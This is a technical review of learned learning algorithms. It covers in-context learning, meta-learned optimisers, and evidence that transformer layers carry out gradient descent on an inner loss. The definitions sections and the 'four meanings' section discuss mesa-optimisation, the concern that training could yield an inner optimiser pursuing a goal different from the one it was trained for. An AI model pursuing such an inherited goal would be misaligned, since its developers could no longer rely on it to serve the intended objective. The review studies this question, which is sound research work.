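# Learned learning algorithms: in-context learning, meta-learned optimisers and the question of an inherited objective

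## Learning that produces a learner: definitions and background

Machine learning usually produces a fixed function. A training procedure adjusts a network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the network translates sentences or labels images well enough, and then stops. Sometimes, though, training produces a system that can itself learn. Given data from a task, the system improves at that task without further use of the procedure that trained it. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it involves two processes. The slower one, outer training, is usually gradient descent on the weights over many tasks or texts. It produces the inner learner, a faster procedure that adapts to one task at a time, often from a handful of examples.

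Researchers do not agree on what one must know about the outer training to predict what the inner learner will learn. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, still lists in-context learning, the best-known form of inner learning, among the phenomena that resist a single theoretical framework. Part of the difficulty is that people call inner learners optimisers and say they have objectives, but mean quite different things by both words.

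### Two cases

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given two worked examples, *night → nuit* and *milk → lait*, followed by *bread →*, a capable model continues with *pain*. If the examples are changed to *night → thgin* and *milk → klim*, the same model continues *bread →* with *daerb*. Its weights are identical in both runs, and the two examples serve the purpose that a training set serves in conventional machine learning.

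Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, named this in-context learning and measured it on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. They typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples in the prompt and never updated the weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. Some of that gain can hardly be learning in the ordinary sense, since a model cannot learn the answer to one trivia question from the answer to another. The examples more likely show the model what sort of answer to give. Brown and colleagues note in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training.

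The engineered case starts from gradient descent, the standard hand-written rule for training a network:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, and $\alpha_t$ is a step size that a person chooses. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the right-hand term with the output of a second network $g$, which has weights $\phi$ of its own:

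$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

Their $g$ was a small LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that carry information from one step to the next. It had two layers of 20 units and handled each weight of the target network separately, with a shared $\phi$ but a separate memory for each weight. It beat four standard optimisers with tuned learning rates, both on random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small classifier of handwritten digits. It kept its lead when they doubled the target network's hidden units from 20 to 40, but failed when they changed the way those units respond to their input from a sigmoid curve to the piecewise-linear ReLU.

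The idea is much older than either case. Schmidhuber wrote about self-referential learning in 1987, and Cotter and Conwell showed in 1990 that a recurrent network with fixed weights can learn, because its circulating signals can store what it has learned. Most early attempts to find such networks automatically used evolutionary search, which limited them to small networks. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) instead used gradient descent from random starting weights, and obtained an LSTM that could approximate any quadratic function from a set family after about 35 examples. The 2016 learned optimiser applied the approach to training larger networks. In 2020, GPT-3 showed inner learning on a wide range of language tasks, though its makers had trained it only to predict text.

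### The two-level problem

One formula covers all of these. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, write it, with slightly different symbols, as

$$\min_{\gamma,\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y,D}\Big[\,L\big(y,\; f_\gamma(x,\, g_\varphi(D))\big)\Big]$$

Outer training draws a task $T$ from the task distribution, which is the collection of tasks with their frequencies. From that task it draws a data set $D$ and one further question $x$ with its correct answer $y$. The procedure $g_\varphi$ turns $D$ into some record of the task, and the predictor $f_\gamma$ uses the record to answer $x$. The loss $L$ scores this answer against $y$. Outer training then adjusts $\varphi$ and $\gamma$ to minimise the meta-objective, which is the average loss over tasks.

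Familiar methods differ in which parts a person writes and which parts outer training fits. The table follows the breakdown by Mittal and colleagues and includes MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which learns only a good starting point for ordinary training.

| Method | What $g$ does with the task's data | Where the task's information ends up | What outer training fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Runs hand-written gradient descent | Weights | Nothing |
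| MAML | Runs gradient descent from a learned start | Weights | The starting weights |
| Learned optimiser | Applies a learned update rule | Another network's weights | The update rule, $g$ |
| In-context learning | Passes the examples along unchanged | The text of the prompt | The predictor, $f$ |

The border between $f$ and $g$ is partly a convention. Anything $g$ computes could be moved into $f$, but not the other way round, because $g$ does not receive the question $x$. As Mittal and colleagues point out, this is a problem for in-context learning, where a single network does the work of both and it is hard to tell which internal signals describe the data set and which belong to the prediction.

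The loss $L$ appears once, at the outer level, and nothing in the formula requires the inner procedure to minimise anything. Suppose, for example, that every task is a coin. Half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half land heads 20% of the time, and the inner learner sees one toss before giving a probability of heads for the next. If that toss is heads, the chance that this is an 80% coin is 0.8, so under squared error the best answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After tails it is 0.32. A lookup table with these two entries solves the two-level problem optimally, and it adapts to data without computing a loss or searching for anything.

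### Three kinds of learned learner

A researcher can deliberately train a sequence model to learn in context. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) describe meta-learning as differing from ordinary learning only in its training data, which consist of many examples from many functions instead of many examples from one. Their simplest experiment used the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. The network saw 100 instances in random order, each lasting 256 steps. At every step it received two new inputs and the correct answer to the previous step, but not the current answer, which it could simply have copied. After training, it needed about ten steps to learn whichever function came next.

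Younger and colleagues then examined the networks' memory cells. Those of the Boolean learner held a four-bit code, just enough to identify the current function among the sixteen. A network trained on a family of functions with three continuous parameters held three continuous values. In both cases, what the inner learner could represent about a task matched the task distribution. The experimenters could see this because they had written the distribution themselves. Researchers who now train small transformers on invented regression problems have the same advantage.

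An ordinary language model acquires the ability to learn from examples as a by-product of its outer training, which minimises the error of next-token prediction over an enormous body of text. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Brown and colleagues suggest that single passages often contain repeated sub-tasks, such as a run of sums or a list of translations, so a model that catches the pattern early predicts the rest of the passage better. If that is right, the task distribution exists only implicitly in the text.

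Almost all current work on in-context learning concerns transformers, and the later arguments need a little of their machinery. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are its activations. The network computes them afresh for every prompt, while the weights stay as training left them. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. For position $i$ it gives each position $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ and then averages according to the scores:

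$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors $q$ and $k$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this as a memory that the network addresses by content: $q_i$ is a request, each $k_j$ an address and each $v_j$ the content stored there. Dividing each exponential by the sum of them all, an operation called a softmax, gives positive coefficients that add up to one, so the output is an average of stored contents that leans towards the addresses matching the request. The condition $j \le i$ means that a token can draw on earlier text and never on later text. Between attention layers a small network transforms each position separately, and every layer adds its result to what was there before. An unanswered question at the end of a prompt can therefore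 draw on the worked examples repeatedly, each time with features that earlier layers have built.

According to Zhao, the weights of such a model store a general procedure, and the activations store what the model has extracted about the current task. Younger and colleagues had described recurrent networks in nearly the same words about 25 years earlier.

Learned update rules, such as the 2016 LSTM, change the weights of a separate target network, which keeps working without the optimiser after the run is over. Someone supplies the loss $f$, and the update rule receives its gradient as an input at every step, so we know which quantity the process is supposed to reduce. In the bread example, nobody supplies a loss during the inner learning. If there is one, the network computes it on its own.

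### The definitions of 2019

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) arrived at a two-level structure in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* from the safety concern that training might produce a system that pursues something other than what its designers trained it for. Much of the later argument uses their terms.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The base optimiser is the training process, typically gradient descent, which searches through possible algorithms for those that score well on the base objective. A mesa-optimiser is an algorithm found by this search that is itself an optimiser, and the mesa-objective is the criterion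 it uses in its own search. (The paper takes *mesa* from Greek as the opposite of *meta*, with *mesa* meaning below and *meta* above.) The mesa-objective is whichever criterion happened to yield good scores on the base objective during training, and no programmer specifies it.

This definition of a mesa-optimiser concerns internal structure, so behaviour cannot settle whether a system meets it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does not optimise anything; the optimiser was the person who designed it. The paper defines a system's behavioural objective as the goal an ideal observer would reconstruct from its behaviour, and even a bottle cap has a trivial one. Like the bottle cap, the two-entry coin table is not a mesa-optimiser, even though it improves with data.

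For the case where the inner search fully succeeds, they summarise the relation between the levels as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

with $\theta$ for the weights, $\pi$ for a policy, and the two $O$s for the two objectives. The earlier two-level formula allowed any procedure at all at the inner level. Here the inner level is a maximisation with a score of its own. Evidence that a network learns in context therefore supports the general formula, and it takes further evidence to support this narrower one.

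Mesa-optimisation has two difficult boundary cases. The first is learned optimisers like the 2016 LSTM, which Hubinger and colleagues (2019) explicitly exclude because optimisation is their assigned task, whereas a mesa-optimiser optimises because doing so helps with some other task. They considered meta-reinforcement learning the existing work closest to mesa-optimisation. In it, an agent with memory earns reward over many related tasks and comes to adapt within each one while its weights stay frozen. The second concerns what counts as "search". A network that reduces an error over several internal steps seems to qualify, while one that reaches the same answer through a closed formula seems not to, although no test of outputs could distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists.

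Researchers have since used the term "mesa-optimization" more loosely. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on compositionality, applies it to the in-context learning algorithm that a network runs in its activations. The review adds that this algorithm can have a different learning rate from outer training, or inductive biases that outer training lacks. That may well be true of a given network, but having an inductive bias is a much weaker property than having a mesa-objective.

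### Four meanings of "carries an objective"

Much of the disagreement about learned learners becomes easier to follow once one asks which of four things a writer has in mind.

The strictest of the four, and the closest to a mesa-objective, is an inner loss. Here the inner procedure computes a measure of error on the data it has seen and changes its activations to reduce that error. People who claim that the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) executes an optimiser are claiming that it has an inner loss. For example, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes in-context learning as implicit finetuning, in which the examples produce gradients and the forward pass applies them.

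An inner learner can also carry a prior, the weight it gives to each possible task before any data arrive. The coin table has such a prior. If the 20% coins become nine times as common as the others and nothing else changes, the table's best answer after a single heads drops from 0.68 to about 0.38. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues described meta-learning as a shift of the prior. This is the central claim of the view that outer training installs a prior and no inner objective. Its supporters can point to *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), where GPT-3's regression from examples matched or slightly beat a standard Bayesian method. That result concerns only GPT-3's outputs, so it doesn't show how GPT-3 produced them. The view that context selects an already learned skill also involves a prior, but a more restricted one. On this view, outer training leaves a stock of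 skills, some more readily available than others, and the examples select one. The four-bit code in the Boolean network fits that description almost exactly.

Outer training selects a learning procedure by some criterion, as all training does, and that criterion can shape how the inner learner behaves whether or not anything inside the system represents it. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored their optimiser on the sum of the losses at every step, because the loss at the last step alone gave too little signal to train on. Their criterion therefore rewarded early progress as well as a good final result. Hochreiter and colleagues report a similar effect. When each function in training lasted 64 examples, the resulting learner needed about 10 examples to learn a new one; when each lasted 1,000, it needed about 50 and ended with a somewhat smaller error. They attribute the slower learning to weaker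 pressure to get the first examples right. The two runs also differed in the number of training passes, so the comparison is only suggestive. The view that a learned update rule carries its training criterion as a bias generalises from effects like these. It holds that the criterion leaves the rule with a lasting preference for some solutions over others, even if the rule does not represent the criterion anywhere.

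Finally, "objective" can mean a goal about states of the world, where the system picks its outputs for their effects outside it. Mesa-optimisation is a safety concern because such a goal might differ from the one that outer training rewarded. None of the four views includes such a goal, not even the view that the network has an inner loss. A transformer that reduces squared error on the number pairs in its prompt has an objective in the strict computational sense, and that objective concerns those pairs. Whether the network also favours outputs for their effects once someone reads them is a separate empirical question, which finding the squared error inside it would not answer.

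## The view that the forward pass runs an optimiser

The claim that a transformer has an inner loss is easiest to check on problems simple enough that we can write down the loss, such as linear regression. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) used linear regression. They hypothesise that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns in context by building a loss from the items so far and running gradient descent on it during the forward pass. They expected their simplified networks to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". The case for the hypothesis is strong within those networks, and a few lines of algebra establish much of it.

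### One attention layer as one gradient step

A constructed example shows the idea. The prompt contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then the query 3. The learner's model is $y = wx$, it starts from $w = 0$, and its loss is the squared error on the pairs:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves $w$ to 1.0 and the prediction for the query to 3.0. Both pairs lie on the line $y = 2x$, so full least squares gives $w = 2$, twice the value after one step, and a prediction of 6.

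Starting from zero, the prediction after one step at rate $\eta$ has two equivalent forms:

$$\hat{y} = \Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x \;=\; \sum_i \eta\, y_i\,(x_i\, x)$$

On the left, a learner first computes a weight from the pairs and then applies it to the query. On the right there is no weight. The query $x$ meets each stored input $x_i$ in a product, and that product determines how much of the stored answer $y_i$ enters the sum. This is what an attention layer does once someone removes the softmax. In such a layer, called linear self-attention, the output at position $i$ is the plain weighted sum

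$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

If the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the answers times the learning rate (0.2 and 0.4), and the query is 3, then the scores are 3 and 6 and the output is 3×0.2 + 6×0.4 = 3.0. The layer and the gradient step give exactly the same result for any set of pairs.

The full construction by von Oswald and colleagues handles inputs and answers with many coordinates and a starting model $W_0$ that need not be zero. Each token holds an input stacked on its answer, and the layer's weight matrices are

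$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

The key and query matrices pick out the input part of each token. The value matrix computes $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the current model's error on pair $i$, which is the same error that appears in the gradient. The matrix $P$ scales the result. (They divide the loss by the number of pairs $N$, so their rate would have to be 0.2 to reproduce the example.)

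The layer updates every token, including those that hold the stored answers, and subtracts from each answer the part that the improved model now explains. In the example, the answers 2 and 4 become 1 and 2, while the query's empty answer slot goes from 0 to −3, which a final change of sign turns into the prediction. A second layer with the same weights then receives the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). It adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) × 3 = 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5, the same value that a second gradient step would give. A third layer gives 5.25. A stack of $K$ layers can therefore carry out $K$ steps of gradient descent on a model that is represented only by its effects on the tokens.

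The layer computes only how a gradient step on $L$ would change the predictions, not the value of $L$ itself. One could also describe a single layer of this kind as kernel smoothing, in which a prediction is a sum of stored answers weighted by their inputs' similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that the two descriptions coincide for one layer, but they argue that deeper networks can revise the stored answers and repeat the process, which has no counterpart in kernel smoothing.

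### What trained layers turned out to compute

The algebra shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, with new problems at every training step. Each problem had its own random weight vector and ten noiseless example pairs, and each input had ten coordinates between −1 and 1. The researchers compared the trained layer with the constructed one, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 problems.

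On another 10,000 problems the two layers made nearly identical predictions. Their predictions also changed by matching amounts when one coordinate of the query changed. For a linear model these amounts, called sensitivities, are the model's weights, so comparing them shows which model each layer has implicitly fitted to the prompt.

Different algorithms can arrive at the same fitted model, so they also looked at the weights. After a correction for scale, a layer whose weights were the average of the trained and the constructed ones had the same loss as either. They also gave both layers inputs larger than any in training, and both got worse in the same way. This happens because a gradient step with a fixed rate overshoots when the inputs are too large. If the numbers in the example are tripled, to (3, 6) and (6, 12), the same rate of 0.1 gives $w = 9$ after one step, although the right value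 is still 2. I expect many algorithms would do well inside the training range, but far fewer would fail outside it in the same way as a gradient step that is too long.

The trained layer was also applied repeatedly, although it had been trained for only a single pass. With full-size updates, both the layer and gradient descent quickly diverged. When each update was scaled down to three quarters of its size, the loss of both fell steadily for 50 steps. The match with gradient descent depended on how many different problems were used in the outer training. Layers trained on a fixed set of 128 problems failed to align with gradient descent, while a few thousand problems were enough for near-perfect agreement.

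Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. A variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ describes them well. Before each step it also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of all inputs in the prompt and $\gamma$ is one extra number. Gradient descent has a familiar problem when the inputs vary a lot in one direction and little in another: any learning rate small enough to be safe in the first direction is slow in the second. GD++ shrinks the dominant directions more than the others, so one rate suits them all better. For a two-layer network that uses the same weights twice, GD++ matched the trained model almost perfectly, and the two sets of weights could again be averaged without hurting performance. For a five-layer network with separate weights, GD++ needed a different $\eta$ and $\gamma$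 at each layer. Its predictions also matched the trained model's, but averaging the two sets of weights after the simple scale correction now made performance worse.

Outer training set the values of $\gamma$, which varied with the task distribution. Two-layer networks trained on prompts of 10 pairs had a $\gamma$ of 0.179, and those trained on prompts of 100 pairs had a $\gamma$ of 0.029. Predicting what such a network will do with a new prompt therefore requires knowing its $\gamma$ values as well as the general form of the algorithm.

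Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which matches gradient descent less closely. In the example, a softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into coefficients of about 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted average of the stored answers 2 and 4 is then 3.9, and no choice of scores could take it above 4. In the experiments, a single softmax head could not match a gradient step even after training. Two heads came much closer because their weights had nearly opposite off-diagonal terms, which cancelled when added and left something close to the linear construction. They still had trouble reaching the loss of gradient descent. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations, also reduced performance and agreement with gradient descent.

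Two further experiments relaxed the assumptions of the construction. In the first, the tasks were sine curves of varying height and phase, which no straight line can fit. A small feedforward network before the attention layer learned features of the input, and the attention layer then behaved like one gradient step on a linear model of those features. In the second, inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, as in a real prompt. A two-layer network trained on this format matched one gradient step, not two. Just before its loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer combined inputs with their answers and the second performed the gradient step. The result required softmax in the first layer, and training took about ten times as long.

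### Why one layer ends up at a gradient step

For a single linear layer, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that training has nothing better to find. A one-dimensional version of the argument is short. Suppose that the true weight $w$ and the $n$ inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A layer that takes one gradient step at rate $\eta$ predicts $\eta S w x$, where $S = \sum_i x_i^2$, and the right answer is $wx$. Its average squared error is therefore proportional to $\mathbb{E}[(\eta S - 1)^2]$, which is smallest at

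$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{\mathbb{E}[S^2]} = \frac{n}{n^2 + 2n} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

With two pairs, the rate that works best on average over the training distribution is 1/4. On the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4) with query 3, an optimally trained layer would then predict 10/4 × 3 = 7.5, which is too high. The exact answer, 6, requires a rate of $1/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared inputs, here 5. The layer can't adjust its rate to each prompt's $S$ because the rate is fixed in its weights. It overshoots here because the inputs 1 and 2 are larger than the training distribution would usually supply.

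The theorem of Ahn and colleagues covers every possible setting of the layer's weights, any number of dimensions, and inputs whose variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ differ by direction. The best layer then takes one gradient step with a separate rate for each direction:

$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

This rate applies to a loss averaged over the $n$ pairs. Scaling a gradient differently in each direction is called preconditioning. With many pairs in the prompt, $\eta_i$ approaches $1/\lambda_i$, which evens out the fast and slow directions. The second term makes every step smaller when there are few pairs, so a small sample has less influence. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved shortly afterwards that gradient descent on the layer's weights reaches this optimum.

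The theorem shows that the agreement with gradient descent in the single-layer experiments was not an accident of one training run, since every fully successful run must reach the same result. It also makes the agreement less surprising, because much of it comes from the architecture. A linear attention layer can compute only a narrow range of functions, and on this task distribution the best of them is a gradient step.

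Ahn and colleagues proved a weaker result for deeper networks. The outer loss has stationary points, where its slope is zero or arbitrarily close to it, at which an $L$-layer network carries out $L$ preconditioned steps. A similar result for layers that can also transform the inputs yields an algorithm that reduces to GD++ when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. Other stationary points exist, and the proofs do not rule out training settling at one of them. In experiments, three-layer networks with weights restricted to the relevant form converged to the predicted solutions, with a loss close to zero.

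A larger and more conventional transformer gets nearer to the exact answer. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained a 16-layer softmax model on regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. Its predictions agreed closely with full least squares, and considerably less with a single gradient step or with methods that copy the answers of the nearest examples. It behaved like a learner that answers 6 rather than 3 in the example. When a prompt held fewer than eight pairs, many weight vectors fitted them perfectly, and the model's predictions followed the smallest such vector, which is the one least squares uses by convention.

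A sixteen-layer transformer could run many gradient steps, but it could also reach the same answer in other ways. Akyürek and colleagues constructed transformer weights that implement two algorithms. One is gradient descent, and the other maintains the exact solution of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and updates it one example at a time. They also found preliminary evidence that the late layers of trained models encode the fitted weight vector. This supports the idea that the activations contain a model, but it does not show which algorithm fits that model, and later papers reach different conclusions about this.

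### From regression to next-token prediction

All of these networks were trained on regression problems laid out as examples and a query, so in a sense they were trained to implement a learning algorithm. Language models are not explicitly trained to do this. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised 2024), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues therefore trained transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence.

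In the simplest version, each sequence traced the path of a point through space. A matrix $W^*$ turned each state into the next, with some noise, and every sequence had its own randomly drawn $W^*$. Memorising one matrix was therefore useless, and a good predictor had to estimate the current one from the states so far. The natural way to do this is to treat every past pair of neighbouring states as a worked example. At time $t$ this gives the loss

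$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Phi$ is the estimate of $W^*$. The sequence 1, 2, 4, for instance, supplies the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with 4 as the new query. Von Oswald and colleagues call $L_t$ the mesa-objective, borrowing the term from Hubinger and colleagues. The outer loss is also a squared error of next-state prediction, but it averages over all sequences and trains the network's weights. The mesa-objective concerns a single sequence and fits $\Phi$, which exists only in the activations.

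Their Proposition 1 extends the earlier construction to this setting. If each token holds the current state, the previous state and an initial prediction, one linear attention layer performs one gradient step on $L_t$ at every position simultaneously. But stacking such layers no longer gives ordinary gradient descent, because each position can draw only on its own past. The revised answers at early positions therefore reflect models fitted to less data, and the resulting bias carries into the later layers.

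Proposition 2 describes a way around this. Least squares with a small penalty on $\Phi$ has the exact solution

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = G_t H_t^{-1} s_t, \qquad G_t = \sum_{t'} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top, \quad H_t = \sum_{t'} s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and with no penalty, $G$ is 10 and $H$ is 5. Dividing the query 3 by $H$ gives 0.6, and multiplying that by $G$ gives the prediction, 6. A linear attention layer cannot divide by $H$, but repeated multiplication by $H$ can approximate the division. Starting from $z = 0$, the rule $z \leftarrow z + 0.1\,(3 - 5z)$ gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, approaching 0.6. In Proposition 2 the early layers run an iteration of this type on the query, and a last layer takes a single gradient step that multiplies by $G$. With well-chosen rates at each layer, a few rounds can give a good approximation. "Gradient descent" is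 a loose name for the whole procedure, since most of the layers solve a system of linear equations and only the last one takes a step on the mesa-objective.

The experiments on single linear layers gave results as clear as the earlier ones. The trained layer carried out the step of Proposition 1 almost exactly when the comparison included a learned starting point $\Phi_0$ and a learned rate. Training on next-state prediction had therefore produced an in-context algorithm similar to MAML.

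Six-layer linear networks were harder to interpret. Their trained weights had a regular block structure, and von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and still describe the network's behaviour. Averaging the compressed and original weights barely affected performance. This is strong evidence of a simple algorithm, but the 16-parameter formula is itself convoluted, and the researchers could not map it exactly onto Proposition 2.

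They turned instead to probes, simple linear decoders trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. They trained one probe to decode the next state. Its accuracy improved with depth and context length, as it should if successive layers refine a prediction, though many other algorithms would produce the same pattern. Another probe, trained to decode the vector $H_t^{-1}s_t$, improved in the same way. This is more specific evidence, because that vector is an intermediate result of solving least squares and appears in neither the input nor the desired output. A probe can show only that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

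The same result held for complete transformers with softmax attention, feedforward layers and normalisation, which received one state per token. These networks had to assemble their own training pairs, and they did so in the first layer. At position 50, that layer's output contained an almost perfect copy of state 49 but little about earlier states. When the observations revealed only part of the underlying state, the first layer kept several past observations. This fits the theory, since the network then needs more than one observation to reconstruct the hidden part of the state.

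Other researchers had already found this copying step in language models, as the first half of a circuit called an induction head. The second half finds an earlier item resembling the current one and predicts whatever followed it. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, this retrieval gives 4, because 2 is the better match under the attention score, whereas regression gives 6. To test whether their networks were doing retrieval or regression, von Oswald and colleagues replaced softmax layers one at a time with linear layers trained to imitate them. Sharp retrieval depends on the softmax, so the replacement should have greatly worsened predictions if the networks relied on retrieval. From the second layer onwards it made little difference, provided the states had enough dimensions. The first layer, which does the copying, could not be replaced.

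Finally, they compared prediction errors as the context grew. A three-layer transformer improved at almost exactly the same rate as three steps of the Proposition 2 algorithm, and a seven-layer transformer at the same rate as seven steps. They had tuned the algorithm's settings to make it perform as well as possible, not to make it match the transformers. The match at three layers is more informative than the one at seven, because more error remains at three layers and two good predictors will look alike whatever their methods.

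After this training, the networks could also solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, a format they had not been trained on, but they were less accurate because they paired every two neighbouring tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as a toy model in which mesa-optimisation occurs. They note that its sequences are continuous and lack the deep hierarchical structure of language.

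### Layers with the inner loss built in

If several trained layers together approximate least squares, a designer can also write one layer that solves it outright. Von Oswald and colleagues call theirs the mesa-layer. At each position it computes

$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_\Phi \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

and outputs $\hat{\Phi}_t q_t$. The keys and values play the part of inputs and answers. On the synthetic sequences, a two-layer network with one softmax layer for copying and one mesa-layer outperformed seven-layer transformers.

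Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the mesa-layer on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Networks with mesa-layers above a first softmax layer consistently beat those with linear attention in the same place. They essentially matched an all-softmax transformer at two layers and came close at four. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as a hint that ordinary transformers may do something similar, but concede that it isn't enough to establish the point. The evidence is weak because a component can improve a language model without resembling anything in the models that lack it.

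The original mesa-layer had to process a text one token at a time, which made training slow on modern hardware. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) removed this obstacle by solving the equations with conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method that can work on many positions in parallel. The paper also placed the layer in a family of recent designs that keep a matrix $\Phi$ as a memory of the text so far and update it by reducing some loss as tokens arrive, a practice known as test-time training. The table illustrates how three of these designs would treat the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, with a rate of 0.1, no forgetting and a negligible penalty.

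| Layer | Inner loss | How the layer reduces it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v\,\Phi k$ on the latest pair | One gradient step per pair | 3.0 |
| DeltaNet | $\tfrac{1}{2}(v - \Phi k)^2$ on the latest pair | One gradient step per pair | 2.76 |
| Mesa-layer | Squared error on all pairs so far | Exact solution | 6.0 |

The loss in the first row rewards $\Phi$ for pointing towards the answer regardless of how far it has already moved, so repeating a pair would push $\Phi$ further each time. DeltaNet's updates depend on the remaining error, so they stop once the prediction is right. They move $\Phi$ to 0.2 after the first pair and to 0.92 after the second.

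Linear attention gives 3.0 here, as it did in the original derivation, which treated it as one step on the squared error of both pairs together. Both descriptions are correct, because the two losses have the same gradient when $\Phi$ is zero. The arithmetic alone therefore does not determine which loss a single linear layer is reducing. Deeper networks provide more evidence because their later layers revise earlier answers, and the remaining error can then make the two gradients differ.

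Other recent designs of this kind change the memory or the update. A design by Sun and colleagues replaces the matrix with a small neural network, which the layer trains as it processes the input. Titans adds momentum, so each update includes part of the previous one. Atlas, from 2025, fits its memory to a sliding window of recent tokens and can also make that memory nonlinear.

In all of these layers, the form of the inner loss is known because a person wrote it. But outer training still produces the keys, values and queries, which determine what features of the text the layer predicts and what it predicts them from. Even if we know that a layer minimises squared error between two learned vectors, we can infer little about its behaviour until we work out what those vectors represent.

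Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNet models with 140 million, 440 million and one billion parameters on SlimPajama, a large text data set, and compared them with transformers and other recurrent models, including Mamba2, xLSTM and DeltaNet. The models differed only in the layer that mixes information between tokens. At every size MesaNet had the lowest perplexity on held-out text, meaning it assigned the highest probability to the words that came next. But a mesa-layer that runs $k$ rounds of conjugate gradients needs roughly $k$ times the arithmetic of linear attention, and the speed tests at one billion parameters used 15 or 30 rounds. The layer can stop early when the equations are easy to solve, so the amount of computation varies with the text.

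The average also doesn't show that the recurrent models, including MesaNet, gained their advantage on tokens early in a sequence, while transformers predicted later tokens better. MesaNet beat the other recurrent models on benchmarks that require information from far back in the text, but it was still worse than transformers at recalling specific items from the context. A transformer can access every earlier token, while MesaNet keeps only a fixed-size summary of them.

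## The view that outer training installs a prior and no inner objective

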